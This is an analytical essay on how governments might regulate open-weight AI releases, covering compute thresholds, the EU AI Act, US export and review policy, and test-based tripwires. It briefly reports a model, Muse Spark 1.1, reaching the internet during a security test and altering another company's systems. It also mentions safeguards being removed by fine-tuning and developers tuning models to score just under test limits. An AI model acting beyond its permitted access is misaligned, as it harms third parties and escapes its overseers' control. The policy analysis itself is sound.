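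Now suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model today, so that either both models are dangerous or neither is. Criminals will have any dangerous ability whatever the first developer does, so waiting no longer prevents the loss of 200. If the first developer's model would still bring its users a benefit of 10 a period, publishing now adds 20, while waiting adds only 10. If those users would be just as happy with the rival's model, publishing adds almost nothing, now or later.

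Developers rarely know in advance what a rival will do. Let q be the chance that the rival publishes today, and assume that the first developer's model would still bring its users 10 a period. Publishing now is worth 20 if the rival publishes and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is 20q. Waiting is worth 10 if the rival publishes and 9 if it does not, so its expected value is 10q + 9(1 − q). The developer should wait only if q is below 9/19, or about 47%. If two careful developers each think the other will probably publish, both may publish even though both would have preferred that neither did.

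This is a strong argument for a binding rule, even if the rule later needs changing. Companies have little reason to trust a rival's voluntary policy, because the rival can revise it without anyone else's agreement. A rule that no company can drop alone makes waiting worthwhile again, at least among the companies it covers. A national rule does not cover foreign rivals, so a government should know how soon those rivals are likely to release their models before it makes its own developers wait.

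These figures are invented, and real developers can't tell a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance with much confidence. But the calculation shows that the most important estimates are the size of the possible loss, how much a test would reveal, and how soon someone else will release a model with the same ability.

### Computing power as a dividing line

Lawmakers who want a clear rule have mostly based it on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. The factor of six covers, for each token, about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25.

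A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the estimate roughly if they know the size of the model and its data. Tests of dangerous abilities have neither advantage. But lawmakers still have to choose the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and well below the 10^26 in California's SB 53. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but it does not require anyone to get permission for a release. The state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only legislators can change them.

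The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger. A developer with better methods can get the same ability from fewer operations, and one that distils another company's model may need fewer still. Some harmful models are also small. *Policy Approaches*, from a 2024 study of open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, points out that people make abusive sexual images with models far below the 10 billion weights at which NTIA's category of "dual-use" models begins. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, came in sizes from 800 million to 8 billion weights. A threshold of 10 billion weights would have missed the models used to make these images, which are the best-documented harm that open models have caused.

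A numerical threshold is more useful for deciding which models to examine than which to forbid. Developers can then tell early whether they need to prepare for tests, and officials don't have to treat a large but harmless model as dangerous. Officials still need another way to deal with small models made for abuse, such as criminal law, which Britain has chosen.

### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

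The EU AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with several ways to depart from it. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations, so many of the most downloaded models fall outside these duties.

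A developer above that level has to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties and from the need for a representative. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, free of charge and under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because outsiders can learn little about either from the weights.

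According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The Commission's *Article 51* page says a model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category.

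Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though that protection has little point once they have released the weights publicly. Testing matters more for an open model than for a closed one, so it makes sense that the Act does not exempt developers of open models from it.

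EU lawmakers expected the threshold to change. The law's explanatory *Recital 111* (European Commission) calls it an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as technology changes. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend it "when necessary" but sets no date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the wider criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

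Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although people expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The law in force on 27 July 2026 still had the 2023 figure of 10^25. The power to revise a rule evidently does not guarantee its use, particularly when each possible change helps some companies and hurts others.

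Revising a compute threshold is difficult partly because it could reasonably move in either direction. Suppose developers need half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability. An ability that took 10^25 operations to reach in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger should therefore fall to about an eighth of its original value. But a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models should rise, because the leading developers now use far more computing power than they did in 2023.

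The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour the second aim, since they treat "most advanced" as a level that moves over time. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so if the threshold kept pace with the frontier, even the best open model in 2027 might be exempt from the extra duties despite having abilities that would have triggered them in 2025. For irreversible releases, it would be safer to also keep a threshold based on a fixed level of danger, and to change it only when defences improve or better evidence appears.

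The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow it to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. If tens of models pass the threshold, the unit would have perhaps one or two people for each, and the same officials would presumably have to supply much of the evidence for changing the threshold.

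### When a modifier becomes responsible

The Commission's guidelines also cover when someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties. The general standard is that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a numerical guide, a modifier normally becomes responsible only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and then has to document only the modification and the new data.

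A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold at which the law presumes that an entirely new model poses systemic risk. Almost nobody who adapts a model will use that much. The Commission intends this, because it does not want to burden the many people who make ordinary improvements.

But the Commission's threshold, a third of the computing power used to train the original model, is a poor measure of danger. Giving a model dangerous knowledge through the kind of hostile training tested in *Deep Ignorance* would take far less. The Commission could keep the threshold for ordinary fine-tuning and apply the underlying standard to anyone who deliberately adds a dangerous ability or removes safeguards. It could do this fairly quickly, since the guidelines are not legally binding and it can change them without amending the Act.

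### Monitoring, export control and voluntary review in the United States

The American government has changed course more often. In its 2024 study, NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. NTIA's *Conclusion* recommends that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with "thresholds of concern" and be ready to act if a model crosses one.

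NTIA preferred monitoring to the alternatives for practical reasons. Immediate restrictions could keep some models from hostile groups, but they would also slow safety research and might drive developers abroad. Leaving everything to the market would make it harder for officials to understand the risks. Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and develop tests. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive, and that a badly run programme could use up public money without reducing the risks much.

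A larger difficulty is that the evidence may come too late. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 was the kind of work NTIA had in mind, but it appeared about three weeks after Z.AI published the weights. It could help defenders prepare and inform a decision about the next model, but it could not affect the release of GLM-5.3. Officials could get earlier warning by watching closed models. Given the recent gap between closed and open models, if a closed model crosses a threshold in January, an open one may cross it by the summer. That leaves officials time to decide what developers must show before publishing a model that capable.

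The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule left out published weights. Officials reasoned that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

The rule also had an unusual way of staying up to date, which was to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. As open models improved, the exemption would have grown without officials having to revise a number. This would have kept the rule current, unlike the EU's, but the exemption could only grow. If a developer had published a dangerous open model, the government would have lost control over equally dangerous closed models.

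The design was never properly tested, because the Trump administration declined to enforce it when compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal rule had lasted four months, less time than many voluntary company policies. How long a rule lasts depends on who can change it. A law passed by Congress is harder to undo than an agency's rule, which may not outlive the administration that wrote it, and an open licence is more durable than either.

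In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because companies may fear export controls or other penalties if they refuse.

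MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the exemption works as reported, the government could review the version Meta can switch off but not the one it will be unable to recall. Whether or not the review is a good idea, it makes little sense to exempt the release that can't be reversed.

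Supporters of the exemption could reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, but reviewers can test what the model can do without them. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. MacCarthy's answer is only partly convincing because a closed developer can limit who fine-tunes its model. The secrecy is harder to defend, because although an unpublished policy is easy to revise, developers can't plan around it and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

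### Fixed procedure, movable thresholds

A government could fix the procedure by law and let the thresholds change. The law would say which models need tests, who tests them, how long the testers have, when officials must give reasons and where a developer can appeal. An agency would set the test scores and computing levels and revise them on a schedule. Bateman and colleagues agreed that release decisions should be consistent, transparent and not arbitrary, and should take the wider public's interests into account. These principles are a minimum for the fixed part. They left the choice of "tripwires", meaning results that would call for a particular response, for further work.

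A tripwire is most useful when the result that triggers it and the consequence are both set before anyone runs the test. For example, an agency could announce that a developer must delay publication for three months if its model, with safeguards removed, can take over a standard simulated network in more than two of ten attempts. During the delay, software companies would use the model to look for flaws in their own products. A developer could run the same test during training and plan for a possible delay. Without a published tripwire, nobody outside Z.AI could judge whether GLM-5.3 had passed.

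If an agency publishes the triggers, a developer may train its model to score just below the limit. The agency can reduce this problem by publishing the pass mark and the kind of test while keeping the individual tasks secret. It should also require new tests when a developer changes a model substantially. No list of triggers will cover a danger that nobody has thought of, so officials would need some power to pause a release for other reasons, perhaps for 30 days. After that, the developer could release the model unless officials had shown evidence to a court.

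There should also be a consequence when officials miss a review date. The EU's experience suggests that an instruction to update a threshold "when necessary" is easy to put off. A law could require a review every six months, which is about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. If officials missed the date, the threshold could lapse, stay where it was or change by a published formula. Letting it lapse would put the most pressure on the agency, but a staffing problem might then allow a dangerous release. A better default would be to keep the testing duty and suspend any power to delay models that pass, so that the agency's inaction couldn't hold up a harmless release.

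Critics say thresholds create a sudden jump in legal risk for open developers. A commentary in AI Frontiers describes laws that exempt small or cheap models but leave developers above the line facing uncertain liability, with "no clear path to compliance". It adds that existing guidance mostly reflects the practices of closed companies.

A developer's duties can increase sharply at a threshold, as they do under the EU's rules. Below the 10^25 threshold, an open-source developer from outside Europe has two of the five basic duties for general-purpose models. Above it, the developer has all five, plus four duties to test the model, reduce systemic risk, report incidents and prevent theft. The open developer therefore goes from two duties to nine, while a closed competitor goes from five to nine. Counting duties is a crude way to measure the burden, since testing costs far more than appointing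 a representative, but the larger increase gives an open developer more reason to stop training just below the threshold.

A government can phase in duties so that they increase less sharply at each computing threshold. A developer might have to publish its own test results at one threshold, pay for independent tests at the next, and face a possible delay only if those tests find a dangerous ability. Crossing a threshold would take the developer some time and money but would not by itself stop a release. Publishing the triggers for a delay would also address much of the complaint about uncertainty, because developers would know which results lead to one.

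Open developers would still face some disadvantages after these changes. If tests find that a model can help people do great harm, a closed developer may be able to sell it behind filters and identity checks, while an open developer may have to delay or abandon the release. A flexible standard would produce the same difference, because it comes from the nature of an open release. The difference is fair when a test has shown the danger, but not when the only evidence is that training took a lot of computing power.

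Changing thresholds can also impose new duties abruptly, since a developer may start training under one limit and finish under a stricter one. For routine duties such as documentation, the agency could let a developer keep the limits in force when training began. It should not do this for severe dangers, because the developer's earlier plans do not reduce the harm from a release that nobody can recall.

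The critics' position is closer to this arrangement than their language suggests. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept requiring frontier developers to get an independent evaluation, share the findings with government testers and document their reasons before release. The two sides still disagree about whether to release a model when the tests are inconclusive. The commentary would let the developer publish unless there is reliable evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Özcan and colleagues would withhold the weights until the developer has shown that release is safe enough.

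The two-period example suggests an answer between these positions. A further delay is worthwhile only if someone can name a test that might change the decision and can finish it before a rival publishes an equivalent model. The law could therefore let officials extend the delay once, for a named test with a deadline. If the result was still unclear, the developer could publish a model whose worst plausible harm was limited, such as help with minor fraud. For a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, the law could leave the burden of proof on the developer, since even a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh many periods of benefit.
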